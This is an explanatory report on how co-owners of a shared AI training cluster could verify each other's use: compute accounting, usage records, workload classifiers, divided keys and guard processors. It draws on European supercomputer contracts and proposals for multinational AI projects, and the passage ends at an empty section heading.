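# Verifying how a jointly owned AI cluster is used when its owners distrust each other

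## What co-owners of a cluster need to know about each other's use

An AI training cluster is a large group of specialised computer chips, wired together so that thousands of them can work on one job. Clusters are expensive, so several states or institutions may choose to buy one jointly. Suppose three invented states, Arden, Breland and Corvia, share a cluster of 10,000 chips. Each is a co-owner with a right to part of the running time. Arden is also the host, which means the cluster is on its territory and its technicians operate it. The three states have signed a contract, but they also compete, and each suspects that a partner may use its share of the time for work it wants to hide. In this setting, verification means finding out what the other owners did with the cluster without revealing too much about one's own work.

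Any job on the cluster is a workload, and the typical one produces a model. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers, the model weights. At the start of a training run, these numbers are close to random. The training code takes a batch of data, compares the model's output with the correct output, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A large run repeats this for weeks or months, and the operators occasionally save a copy of the current weights, called a checkpoint. The end result is a file of weights that its owner can load on other chips. Running the model there to answer users' requests is also a workload.

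*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues in a group centred on the University of Oxford, describes three ingredients of a model: data, algorithms and compute, meaning the chips that do the calculating. Only compute is physical. A thief can steal a model's weights by copying the file, which leaves the owner's working copy unchanged, whereas stealing uranium leaves the store short. The computer may keep a log of who read the file, but in the example that log sits on machines that Arden's technicians maintain.

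### Four questions, and the conflict among them

Each co-owner needs to know what ran on the shared cluster, which model resulted, whether anything ran that nobody declared, and whether its own data and weights stayed secret.

Suppose Breland declares that it spent March training a weather-forecasting model. Arden and Corvia want to know whether that is true. They also want to know that the file Breland later submits for a safety test is the one the March run produced, which an honest account of the run would not prove. Undeclared work is a separate worry, because a true declaration can still leave something out. Breland has training data on disks in another country and wants some assurance that nobody there has read it.

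Breland could end its partners' doubts by handing over its data, its code and all its checkpoints, but that would give away the model. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. They cite the earlier case of Iraq, where Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors because he feared they would expose the apparatus that protected his regime. They say the severity of the tradeoff depends on how sensitive the information is, what the other side's intelligence services already know, and how much a check reveals beyond the fact in dispute.

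Engineers can reduce that surplus. A test that returns only "complies" or "does not comply" reveals a single bit, while the weights of a large model may fill terabytes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws this comparison but cautions that even a few kilobytes of results could leak an algorithm or a little of the training data.

A hash commitment lets a co-owner commit to its account early while keeping the contents private. Software can reduce a file of any length to a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, any change to the file gives a different one, and nobody can in practice reconstruct the file from the hash. Breland gives its partners the hashes of its data, code and checkpoints as the run proceeds, and keeps the files. If a dispute over files hashed in March comes up in June, Breland opens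 them inside a protected computer, which recalculates the hashes and compares them with the ones the partners hold. A match proves that nobody has altered the files since March, but the partners need another check to establish that the files were a true record in the first place, such as re-execution, which means running part of the declared workload again to see whether it gives the declared result.

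### Four subgoals and six layers

Researchers who study these problems call the party that shows what it ran the prover and the party that checks the verifier. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research institute RAND, built a framework around these two roles. They started from the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors ask whether a state's declaration of its nuclear material is correct and whether it is complete. They applied these two questions to AI and divided them further into four subgoals.

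| Subgoal | What the verifier checks | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared workloads took place as declared, and the declared models and outputs came from them | Breland's weather model really came from the data and code it named |
| 1.B | The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require | The weather model passes the agreed safety tests |
| 2.A | No large undeclared workload ran on a known cluster | Arden did not train a second model on the shared chips |
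| 2.B | No large undeclared cluster exists | Corvia has no secret cluster at home |

If all four subgoals hold, every large use of AI chips complies with the rules. If one is weak, strength in the others helps little, since a party that means to cheat will do it where it is least likely to get caught. The chance of detecting a violation is therefore roughly the smallest of the four chances, min(*p*₁ₐ, *p*₁ᵦ, *p*₂ₐ, *p*₂ᵦ), though Baker and colleagues point out that someone could spread small violations over several subgoals.

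The framework does not fit a shared cluster perfectly. Checking what ran and which model it produced falls under subgoal 1.A, and detecting undeclared work on the cluster falls under 2.A, but secrecy has no subgoal of its own. Baker and colleagues instead require methods that let the prover submit its weights, data and code for testing without the verifier reading them. That makes sense when the prover keeps its files in its own building. Breland keeps its files in Arden's building, so it wants evidence about Arden's conduct as host as well as discretion from its inspectors. The framework also defines "large" work as occupying thousands of high-end chips for months, while a co-owner may care about much smaller jobs, particularly a job that copied the co-owner's model.

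Subgoal 2.A requires proof that something did not happen, which is usually harder to supply than proof that something did. Harack and colleagues see a partial solution in compute accounting. Chips are finite, so the more of their time the parties can explain, the less remains for hidden use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier confirms the register, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

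In a thirty-day month, 10,000 chips offer 7.2 million chip-hours. Suppose the three owners' workloads account for 6.6 million and idle time for 500,000. That leaves 100,000 chip-hours unexplained, as much as 139 chips could provide if they ran all month. Confirming these figures is harder than adding them up. An owner could make the totals match with a false declaration, so compute accounting depends on subgoal 1.A. Measurements also have errors. If the owners could establish the total amount of work only to within 5 per cent, the uncertainty would equal the work of 500 chips for the month.

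Baker and colleagues sort the methods into six layers, each of which should in principle cover all four subgoals alone. One layer uses security features inside the chips, such as attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about itself and its software. Two use added devices: network taps, which copy the traffic in a cable, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the layers based on chips and devices until much more research is done. The layers based on people need less preparation, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

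*Verification of Frontier AI*, a six-page brief published by the UN Scientific Advisory Board in June 2025, considers what outsiders might confirm about advanced AI without compromising its security or its owners' trade secrets. The candidates include the number of chips in use, their energy consumption, the data and training practices, the location of the machines and the industry that uses them. Even developers lack reliable ways to read a model's inner workings, which limits what any test under subgoal 1.B can establish. When the Board asked whether verification hardware could serve states that distrust each other, experts' estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The brief is not independent of the reports above, because Mauricio Baker, Ben Harack and Aaron Scher took part in the roundtable that informed it.

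### A shared cluster and a rival's cluster

Most published designs are for verifying a rival's cluster, not a shared one. Scher and Thiergart imagine the US and Chinese governments checking each other's compliance with a treaty. Baker and colleagues want methods that work against states determined to hide what they do. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in this direction. In its design, the prover operates the cluster, the verifier receives only hashes, and the equipment between them contains no processor that both sides have to trust. In all three, the verifier is an outsider checking a cluster that someone else chose and built.

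Co-owners can start earlier than rivals can. Before they buy anything, they can agree on the chips, cabling, meters and building plan, and they can have their own engineers watch the installation. Existing hardware is one of the main obstacles for rivals. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million AI chips, if their security features proved inadequate, would cost about $120 billion. Three states that have yet to order 10,000 chips would avoid such a replacement cost, but they still have to find a chip model that all three will trust.

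Co-owners can also make the permanent presence of inspectors a term of the purchase contract, whereas a rival with its own cluster may refuse to admit them. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. For example, inspectors can count chips, and cameras can show whether any have been removed.

Arden, however, hosts the cluster. Even if it guards the site jointly with its partners, or leaves a section entirely to them, as states leave embassies to the countries that occupy them, it can still decide which people and equipment reach the gate and monitor the signals that leave the building. In the worst case it can take the site by force, and Harack and colleagues hold that every scheme has to assume this possibility. They also observe that a location that makes Arden more confident that its data are safe tends to make Breland and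 Corvia less confident about theirs.

One option is to put the cluster in a fourth country. Harack and colleagues describe a "neutral mutually verified data center" where nothing enters or leaves without both sides' agreement, and where checks run on site so that sensitive files are never sent elsewhere. They think construction could begin immediately, but they also identify security problems that have no robust published solution.

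Every owner of a shared cluster is both prover and verifier on the same machine, often in the same week. Rivals with separate data centres can also hold both roles by opening their sites to each other, but if 100,000 chip-hours go missing at one site, its owner has to explain them. In the joint cluster, Breland, Corvia, Arden or a fault in the meters could be responsible. Baker and colleagues discuss a similar problem between cloud companies and their customers, and suggest reporting duties as a way to assign blame. A host is well placed to notice misuse on its own territory, so its failure to report would count against it.

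Harack and colleagues judge agreements to pool AI resources verifiable today, whereas they rate rules on what rivals compute in their own data centres as unverifiable now but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They reason that states design common institutions to give members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the pool. The precedents mostly concern lower stakes, though they include the European Coal and Steel Community, which managed industries that its members needed for war. This judgement suits an institution that runs one common programme with records open to all members, and shared AI projects of that type have already been proposed. It fits less well where each owner runs private workloads, because members then need to know what the others computed, and for rules of that kind Harack and colleagues refer back to the methods they consider unready.

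### Beyond the shared cluster

Even the best checks on a single cluster cannot show what Breland does with its weights after taking them home. They also cannot show whether the agreed rules were sensible, or make anyone punish a breach. The largest gap is subgoal 2.B, because a co-owner may follow every rule on the shared chips and do its forbidden work on others. Cankaya and colleagues therefore place undeclared clusters outside the scope of their design.

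*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that they focus more on supervising known sites than on finding unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden clusters to fail first as the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owning company. Epoch AI identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the total, in a survey confined to large sites. Satellites reliably find facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A secret cluster the same size as the one in Arden would be right at that limit.

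Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the factory onwards, because few companies make them and because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Joint ownership helps modestly. A state no longer has sole possession of the chips it places in a common cluster, and Harack and colleagues expect such pooling to make claims about the state's remaining chips easier to verify.

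## Europe's jointly owned supercomputers and their usage records

European states already own large computers together and keep records of who uses them. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is an EU body whose members are the Union, participating states and some private partners. It buys supercomputers, places each one in a member state and divides up the computing time. Its members are political allies and share a legal order, so EuroHPC's paperwork is a good guide to what co-owners write down when they mostly trust each other.

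### Who pays, who owns and who hosts

One of EuroHPC JU's machines, LUMI, is in Kajaani, Finland. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers* lists it eleventh in the November 2026 edition of the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest computers. CSC, a Finnish computing centre, hosts LUMI and signed the hosting agreement in November 2019 (LUMI, 2019).

Half of LUMI's resources belong to EuroHPC and half to a consortium of countries, according to LUMI's *Resource allocation*. Each country's share of the consortium's half depends on how much it paid. The Netherlands joined the consortium's ten existing members, including Finland, according to IT4Innovations' *The Netherlands joins the LUMI consortium*. Sweden paid about 3.5 per cent of the funding and has a corresponding share of the machine, according to *LUMI Sweden*, by the Swedish supercomputing organisation NAISS. LUMI's successor, LUMI-AI,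 follows the same pattern. Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* puts the budget at over €612 million, half of it from EuroHPC, and Norway's contribution at €20.4 million for just over 3 per cent of the machine.

The 2021 regulation that governs EuroHPC (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) makes EuroHPC the sole owner of the most powerful machines bought under it, although the Union pays at most half of their cost and the participating states pay the rest. In return, the states receive computing time, which they divide among themselves. The Union's share of the time must be proportional to its funding. EuroHPC and the states' authorities jointly own mid-range machines, for which the Union pays up to 35 per cent of the cost.

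The regulation also requires EuroHPC to have a contract with each host, which must specify how the host will account for computing time. The contract obliges the host to set up a certified audit procedure and to report every year on how the time was used. These contracts follow templates. When EuroHPC began buying machines designed for AI, its board approved a model contract for them and reserved the right to approve any deviation from it (EuroHPC JU, *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 67/2024*, 2024).

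### From application to usage report

A Swedish research group that wants to train a language model on LUMI can apply for part of Sweden's national share or answer a EuroHPC call, where reviewers assess the proposal. According to LUMI's *Get Started*, every project receives a budget of GPU-hours, CPU-hours and storage hours. GPUs are the chips that do most AI training, CPUs are general-purpose processors, and one GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour.

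The group then submits its job to a queue. A program called the scheduler sets when the job starts and which chips it runs on. It records who submitted the job, which project's allocation of computing time it uses, how many chips it occupied, and when it began and ended. A job that holds 64 GPUs for 48 hours uses 3,072 GPU-hours of the project's allocation.

EuroHPC JU's *Hosting Agreement* (2022), a draft contract for mid-range machines, requires the host to store usage data in a "traceable and auditable way" and send EuroHPC a quarterly report with monthly figures. These include the number of submitted, completed and failed jobs in each queue, the number of jobs per user, the average job size, and the average waiting and completion times. If CSC reported on LUMI in this format, EuroHPC could see how many jobs the Swedish group had submitted, but the 64 GPUs and the 48 hours would be included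 only in averages. An auditor who wanted those details would need the scheduler's own records.

Even those records do not show what the code was for or which model it produced. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, studied the equivalent records at commercial cloud companies, using privacy policies, public datasets and interviews with six providers. The companies log the hardware a customer requests, the hours it runs and usually its power consumption and network traffic. They do not collect the customer's code, data or training settings, and they generally design their services so that the provider cannot inspect these, which customers prefer. If Breland, from the earlier example, used 500,000 chip-hours in March, its bill would look the same whether it had trained the declared weather model or something else.

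Heim and colleagues also asked who could falsify each type of record. Customers can lie about their identity, and they can disguise a workload, though this slows it somewhat. They can hardly alter the billing data, because the provider collects them. On a shared cluster this protects the host from its partners but does not protect the partners, because the host's staff run the scheduler, the database and the meters. Under EuroHPC's draft contract, the host also writes the reports and organises the audit procedure.

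The draft includes safeguards against a dishonest host. Audit data must be "non-repudiated", meaning that whoever made an entry cannot later deny it. The host has to keep the records online for at least 90 days and offline for longer. EuroHPC can send its own staff or outside auditors to the site with seven days' notice, and the European Commission, the EU's anti-fraud office and the European Court of Auditors can also carry out checks. A clause on conflicts of interest mentions "political or national affinity". These rules would make it risky for a technician to change an entry to favour a colleague. But if the host itself wanted to deceive its partners, the auditors would be working mainly from data the host had produced. The draft's list of auditors also leaves out the other states in the consortium, which would have to secure any right to audit in their own agreement with the host.

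Usage records cannot show whether a partner's files stayed secret. The draft requires the host to protect trade secrets and monitor network traffic, but partners must again rely on the host to do so. Heim and colleagues consider cloud companies' usual security good enough against opportunistic thieves but "almost certainly inadequate" against state-backed hackers.

### Balancing the chip-hours

Scheduler records allow a simple form of compute accounting, comparable to the balances that nuclear inspectors draw up for uranium. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours a month. If the owners declare workloads of 6.9 million chip-hours and the scheduler records 0.2 million as idle, 100,000 chip-hours are again unaccounted for.

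That gap equals ten hours' use of the whole cluster. A partner with a share like Sweden's would be entitled to 252,000 chip-hours a month, and the gap is about two fifths of that.

The gap is small compared with the largest training runs. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in a since-revoked 2023 US executive order, would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. That is roughly 130 million chip-hours, or 1,300 times the gap. The missing chip-hours are too few for such a run but enough to adapt an existing model to a new task.

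EuroHPC's draft contract has looser tolerances than this balance would need. After the first three months, the host must keep the machine available for more than 97 per cent of each month. In the example, outages could take up almost 216,000 chip-hours without breaching that target, more than twice the missing amount. The target for use is 75 per cent of the core-hours (a core is one calculating unit of a processor). These margins are reasonable for partners who want value for money, but partners looking for hidden work would have to examine the outage log as closely as the list of jobs.

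A further difficulty is that chip-hours measure how long a job held its chips, which is only loosely related to how much it calculated. Heim and colleagues therefore distinguish two estimates. The theoretical one needs only billing data:

operations = number of chips × top speed of a chip × time × assumed utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the top speed that the chips actually reach. A job that reaches 40 per cent does a third more calculation than one that reaches 30 per cent, yet both cost the same number of chip-hours. The empirical estimate replaces the assumption with measurements, such as counters inside the chips, traffic between them and power consumption. It is more precise, but it still gives only an upper limit for any particular workload, because some of the operations may have served another purpose. Power consumption is an awkward proxy, since it does not rise in proportion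 to the work done. (Measuring a chip's electric current to check its declared work is a separate line of research.)

### Guessing the type of workload

The same technical data can help indicate what type of work a job did. A large training run typically uses thousands of chips at a steady rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little communication with the internet. A scientific simulation on the same chips tends to produce different patterns. Researchers have trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into categories, to recognise these differences.

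Heim and colleagues reported in 2024 that classifiers had distinguished AI workloads "across ten different model architectures" with 95 per cent accuracy. The figure comes from a 2022 study by Weiss and colleagues, who used measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It is often cited as software's accuracy in telling AI training from other work, which may be a somewhat different task. Other studies of scientific computing came close to the same accuracy, some of them using only data on power consumption.

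Heim and colleagues doubted that this performance would carry over to commercial clusters. The researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, so the software and datasets were more uniform than they would be in practice, and they had tested few types and sizes of hardware. An error rate of 5 per cent could also be too high. If 20 of 1,000 jobs were undeclared training runs and the classifier misclassified 5 per cent of each kind of job, it would catch 19 of the 20 but also flag 49 of the other 980, so most of its 68 alarms would be false. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare what they are running, comparing the declaration with the classifier's result, and investigating further where the two differ or the result is uncertain.

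Two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated billing records as ready for use, and classifiers as ready where users cooperate. The main doubt remained, because nobody had systematically tested how accurate they are when users try to deceive them, which is the case that matters between co-owners who distrust each other. No published study had established how often detection based on power consumption raises false alarms. In both papers, the operator monitors its customers. If Breland suspects Arden, the host, even a perfect classifier could only give Breland conclusions drawn from Arden's data.

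### The planned AI gigafactories

The next generation of European machines will be much larger, and private companies will probably pay most of the cost. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) sets the rules for "AI gigafactories", sites that can train and run very large models. The Council expects the next frontier models to need at least three to four times as many advanced chips as EuroHPC's strongest existing AI sites have. The Union will pay up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of the computing equipment, or commit to buying the same value of computing time. One or more states must at least match this, and a consortium that may include private companies covers the rest. If the Union and the states each pay 17 per cent, the consortium pays 66 per cent.

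Where the Union helps pay for the equipment, EuroHPC will own the corresponding share for at least five years. The Union and the states will again receive computing time in proportion to their contributions, and the states' votes on the public oversight of each site will be weighted by what they contribute. A public governance body will have to approve changes to a site's control or strategic purpose, and access agreements with foreign entities that raise security concerns, but not individual workloads.

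The reporting duty is narrower than the one in the 2021 regulation, which covers the use of access time in general. A gigafactory's host must submit an annual audit report and data on the use of the *Union's* time, which might be 17 per cent of the total or less. That is not enough to account for all of a site's chip-hours. Each participating state's agreement with EuroHPC must contain its own reporting and audit requirements, and each hosting agreement must provide for "effective and proportionate scrutiny" by the Union. Whether these will cover the consortium's time depends on contracts that the regulation leaves to the parties. A gigafactory can also extend over several countries with a host in each, so a suspicious partner would have to combine records from several operators. Ansari notes that classifiers become less accurate when a training run is distributed across providers.

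The new rules also allow for more sensitive work. The 2021 regulation said that use of EuroHPC's machines should "focus on civilian applications", while allowing access in cases the Union considered essential to its security and defence. The 2026 amendment removes the phrase about civilian applications and requires EuroHPC's board to set rules for security projects on the Union's share of the gigafactories. Such projects increase both partners' reasons to ask what ran and users' reasons to withhold it.

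EuroHPC's usage records have been adequate so far because the partners also have legal protection. EU law governs the hosting agreements, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has jurisdiction over disputes. Under the draft contract, a host that persistently fails to meet its obligations on time can owe up to €1 million a year in agreed damages, and it is liable for the full loss if it acted with wilful misconduct or gross negligence. With that protection, a record that the host keeps and an auditor samples is enough to settle a bill, but it was never meant to convince a partner who thinks the host is lying. Breland cannot take Arden to a court that both of them obey, so it would need evidence that Arden could not have made up.

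## Proposals for a multinational AI project with shared control

Several proposals for joint AI development rest on the idea that partners who cannot take a host to court might still refuse to let it run the machines alone. These proposals would divide among the owners the power to stop the chips, start a training run or open the finished model.

### Intelsat for AGI

The most concrete plan, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) by the research organisation Forethought, includes a draft treaty. It proposes that a group of governments jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites.

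Nine states would found the project. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are important to the supply of chips. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them. Later members could buy another 23 per cent, and the last 10 per cent would go to countries that keep to the project's rules. Only countries would have votes, which would be allocated according to their equity.

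With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The founders' agreement matters most at the beginning, because if only the founders had votes, the United States would hold 52 out of 67, or 78 per cent, and would pass the two-thirds mark by itself. But Forethought's draft treaty leaves out the founders' agreement and mentions only two thirds of the votes.

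One or more AI companies would develop the models under contract. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Forethought worries that the United States might seize the data centres once AGI exists, so it proposes two safeguards. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to "kill switches" that stop the data centres, though the plan does not specify whether one founder could use them alone. The project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so nobody could read them unless six founders agreed.

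The newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, says in a footnote that the United States might not accept the switches. It suggests a milder arrangement where each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy its own share if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. The United States would then keep its chips even if its partners destroyed theirs.

A founder would need to know what the chips were doing before it could sensibly stop them, but the plan contains almost nothing on how it would find out. Outside the project, the draft treaty allows members to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations only with the project's approval, and requires them to accept oversight to verify that the model is not learning to automate AI research. How to verify this remains an open question. The threshold is also high. At the rate Heim and colleagues assumed,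 the 10,000 chips in Arden would take about 15 years to reach it. For the project's own data centres, the draft includes no duty to report what ran and no right to inspect.

### The Oxford blueprint

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership without the United States or China. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the memo, and its authors include Ben Harack, whose report on verification appeared four months earlier. The members would be "bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some computing power, but not enough to keep up with the leading AI developers on their own. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. They want the partnership to draw on Europe's public supercomputers and planned gigafactories.

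The blueprint is looser than Forethought's plan. It proposes a few core sites, fewer than there are member states, and appointed leaders who can act quickly under the members' oversight. It lets the founders decide voting shares and does not include stop switches or divided keys.

With fewer sites than members, some members would have to run their work in another member's country. Abecassis and colleagues note that a foreign provider outside the project might cut off access, fail to protect data or manipulate a model's behaviour, and they say better hardware security and verification could one day reduce that risk. They do not discuss the same risk from a fellow member. They point to French-British work on federated learning, in which each centre trains on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. This helps a member keep its data at home, but it does not let the others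 check what else a centre is running.

Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that if states put all their most advanced AI development into one shared project, openness and secrecy would not conflict inside it. On this argument, the project itself would need little checking, though verification hardware would still help confirm that nobody was developing such models elsewhere. Like Harack and colleagues' favourable view of pooled projects, the argument applies best where the records are open to all members. It applies less well to Forethought's project, where strict security would presumably limit who sees the work and a contractor would carry it out.

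### A key in nine parts

Forethought suggests dividing control of the weights with Shamir's secret sharing or a similar method. The simplest way is to encrypt the weights, scrambling them so that only someone with the right key (a large random number) can read them, and then divide the key rather than the encrypted file.

Suppose the key is 7 and any two of Arden, Breland and Corvia should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random line that has height 7 at *x* = 0, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*. Arden receives the point (1, 10), Breland (2, 13) and Corvia (3, 16). Any two of these points determine the line, and so the key. But a line can be drawn from any one point to every possible height at *x* = 0, so Arden alone cannot rule out any key.

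For six founders out of nine, the computer uses a curve with five random coefficients instead of a line:

*f*(*x*) = *k* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Here *k* is the key, and founder number *i* receives the value *f*(*i*). Six points determine such a curve, so any six founders can calculate *k*. Five points do not. For every possible value of *k*, exactly one curve of this form passes through the five points and through *k* at *x* = 0. All keys therefore remain equally likely, and five founders who pool their shares learn nothing about the right one. (In practice the computer keeps only the remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes this exactly true.)

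This arrangement would give the allies more power than their votes do. Any six founders could decrypt the file, and 28 of the 84 possible groups of six exclude the United States, which would need five partners to decrypt it. Any four founders could block decryption by withholding their shares, but the file could still be decrypted if three founders lost theirs.

Secret sharing only protects a stored file, though, and chips normally have to work on readable weights while a model trains or answers requests. Once six founders have reconstructed the key, the method also can't stop anyone who has seen it from keeping a copy. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses a tighter form of control called model splitting, which it lists as an open research problem. Each party would permanently hold a different part of the weights, so training or using the model would require everyone's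 participation each time.

### Training runs that need several signatures

Owners could also share control over the start of a run. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives the simplest example, a computer that will not execute a program until several users have entered their passwords. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes AI chips that would begin a workload only if all the required parties had signed it cryptographically. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Breland might submit a description of its March run with hashes of the code and data, Arden and Corvia would sign it, and the chips would check the signatures before starting the run.

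*Computing Power* calls the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. It also notes that the signatories have to know enough about a run to judge it, but some of the details may be secret. Distrustful co-owners would face this problem immediately. One possible remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In April 2026, Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware-level mechanisms for governing AI. Several appear in more than one row below because they have an easier and a harder version.

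| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Production systems or working prototypes exist | Cloud billing records; workload classifiers for cooperative users; coarse power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; cloud access control; export controls; licences based on developers' reports |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Classifiers that withstand deception; customer identity checks; location tracking by software; chip registries; attestation with commercial chips; external limits on networking; controls on chipmaking supplies |
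| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | Metering inside the chip; attestation of whole workloads; attestation that withstands states; proof of training; FlexHEG; off-switches in chips; remote disabling; licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Approval of training runs by several parties; networking limits inside the chip |

Multiparty approval is the only mechanism Ansari rates as speculative in every version. No prototype existed, and nobody had settled how to manage the keys, who should choose the signatories, what happens if a signatory doesn't respond, or how much delay the signatures would add. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the published literature, so they could leave out secret work by governments or chip companies.

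*Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024) describes a research system that already does something similar for data. The owners of the datasets and the owner of the model each encrypt their files with their own keys. A key service uses attestation to check that the machine is running the agreed software in a protected part of its chips. It then releases the keys for that session and discards its own copies, so the model's owner cannot train on the same data again without involving the data owners. Multiparty approval would control the use of the chips rather than of particular files, so it would also cover jobs that use none of the partners' files.

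Even a working approval system would leave most of the co-owners' questions open. If Arden, Breland and Corvia all sign the March run, their signatures prove only that they consented to a description, not that the description was honest, that the chips followed it for the next four weeks, or that the file Breland took home came from that run. The other shared controls have similar limits. A stop switch ends a workload without revealing what it was, and a divided key shows who agreed to open a file but not how the file was made. If no chip could run without signatures, approval would narrow the search for undeclared work, because any unsigned job would be a violation. But the owners would still need evidence that every chip enforced the rule.

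### A guard processor beside each chip

The proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, combines shared control with a record of use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a small "guarantee processor". This processor would check the AI chip's work and issue a signed statement, for example that a training run had stayed below a certain number of operations. The partners would learn that fact without seeing the exact number, the code or the weights. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work.

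In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) prefer to put the guard on the path that data take into and out of the AI chip, possibly by adapting the existing network card. From there it could observe the traffic between chips and read parts of their memory. It might also monitor the chip's incoming instructions, power use and built-in performance counters. False records would be harder to keep consistent across several independent sources.

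The simplest log would be a set of hashes of the chip's memory, taken at random moments. In a later audit, the developer would hand over the full memory copies, which must match the hashes, and the code and data needed to show how one state led to the next. Because this exposes a great deal, Petrie and Aarne would prefer to have the guard do the checking. The software would report each operation to the guard as it happened, and the guard would recompute a random sample. Petrie and Aarne want the guard to be powerful enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, or about half a per cent of the total.

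One check has been worked out in detail, a count of all the operations that contributed to a result. Every guard keeps a list of chips and the number of operations each has performed. It attaches this list to any data it sends, and the receiving guard adds the new entries to its own list and keeps the higher number for any chip on both lists. A single running total would count some operations twice. If one chip performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, the first chip would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, the total is 3,000, which is correct. A list for a million chips would be about 30 megabytes.

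This would give more direct evidence of what ran than any signature. If the guards covered every chip, their records could also support compute accounting.

The guard could enforce rules as well as record compliance with them. It might block the training of a model above an agreed size, require several governments' approval for a large run, or let weights leave the case only in encrypted form. The owners would change the rules by sending the guards new software. Each guard would install an update only after verifying signatures from enough different authorised parties, say two out of three. Important changes could require more signatures than small ones, and an update could change who had to sign the next one. Updates could also expire after about three months, so that nobody could keep running under old rules.

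The scheme depends on the case and on trust in the people who made the guard processor. Petrie and Aarne say verification needs only a case that reveals tampering, while enforcement needs one that disables the chip before an intruder can get round the rules. They think states could probably defeat the best cases available today, although the cost per chip is hard to estimate. They add that two rival blocs could each make a guard processor. Every chip would contain both and lock if their outputs differed.

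They also recommend detailed tests on a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If someone had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. The same rate would be far too low for a single cluster. The owners would test only ten of Arden's 10,000 chips, and if 100 were compromised, they would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding any. They would have to test roughly 300 chips to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

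FlexHEG is still mostly a design. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power use, but Ansari found in April 2026 that nobody had built the full architecture or tested it against physical attacks. Petrie and Aarne wanted it ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. Their plan for outside engineers would cost $10 million to $100 million and take two to four years if the parts were easy to add to existing machines. If chip companies had to build the guard into their own products, the new chips could take about four to eight years to displace the old ones.

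### Deadlock and abuse

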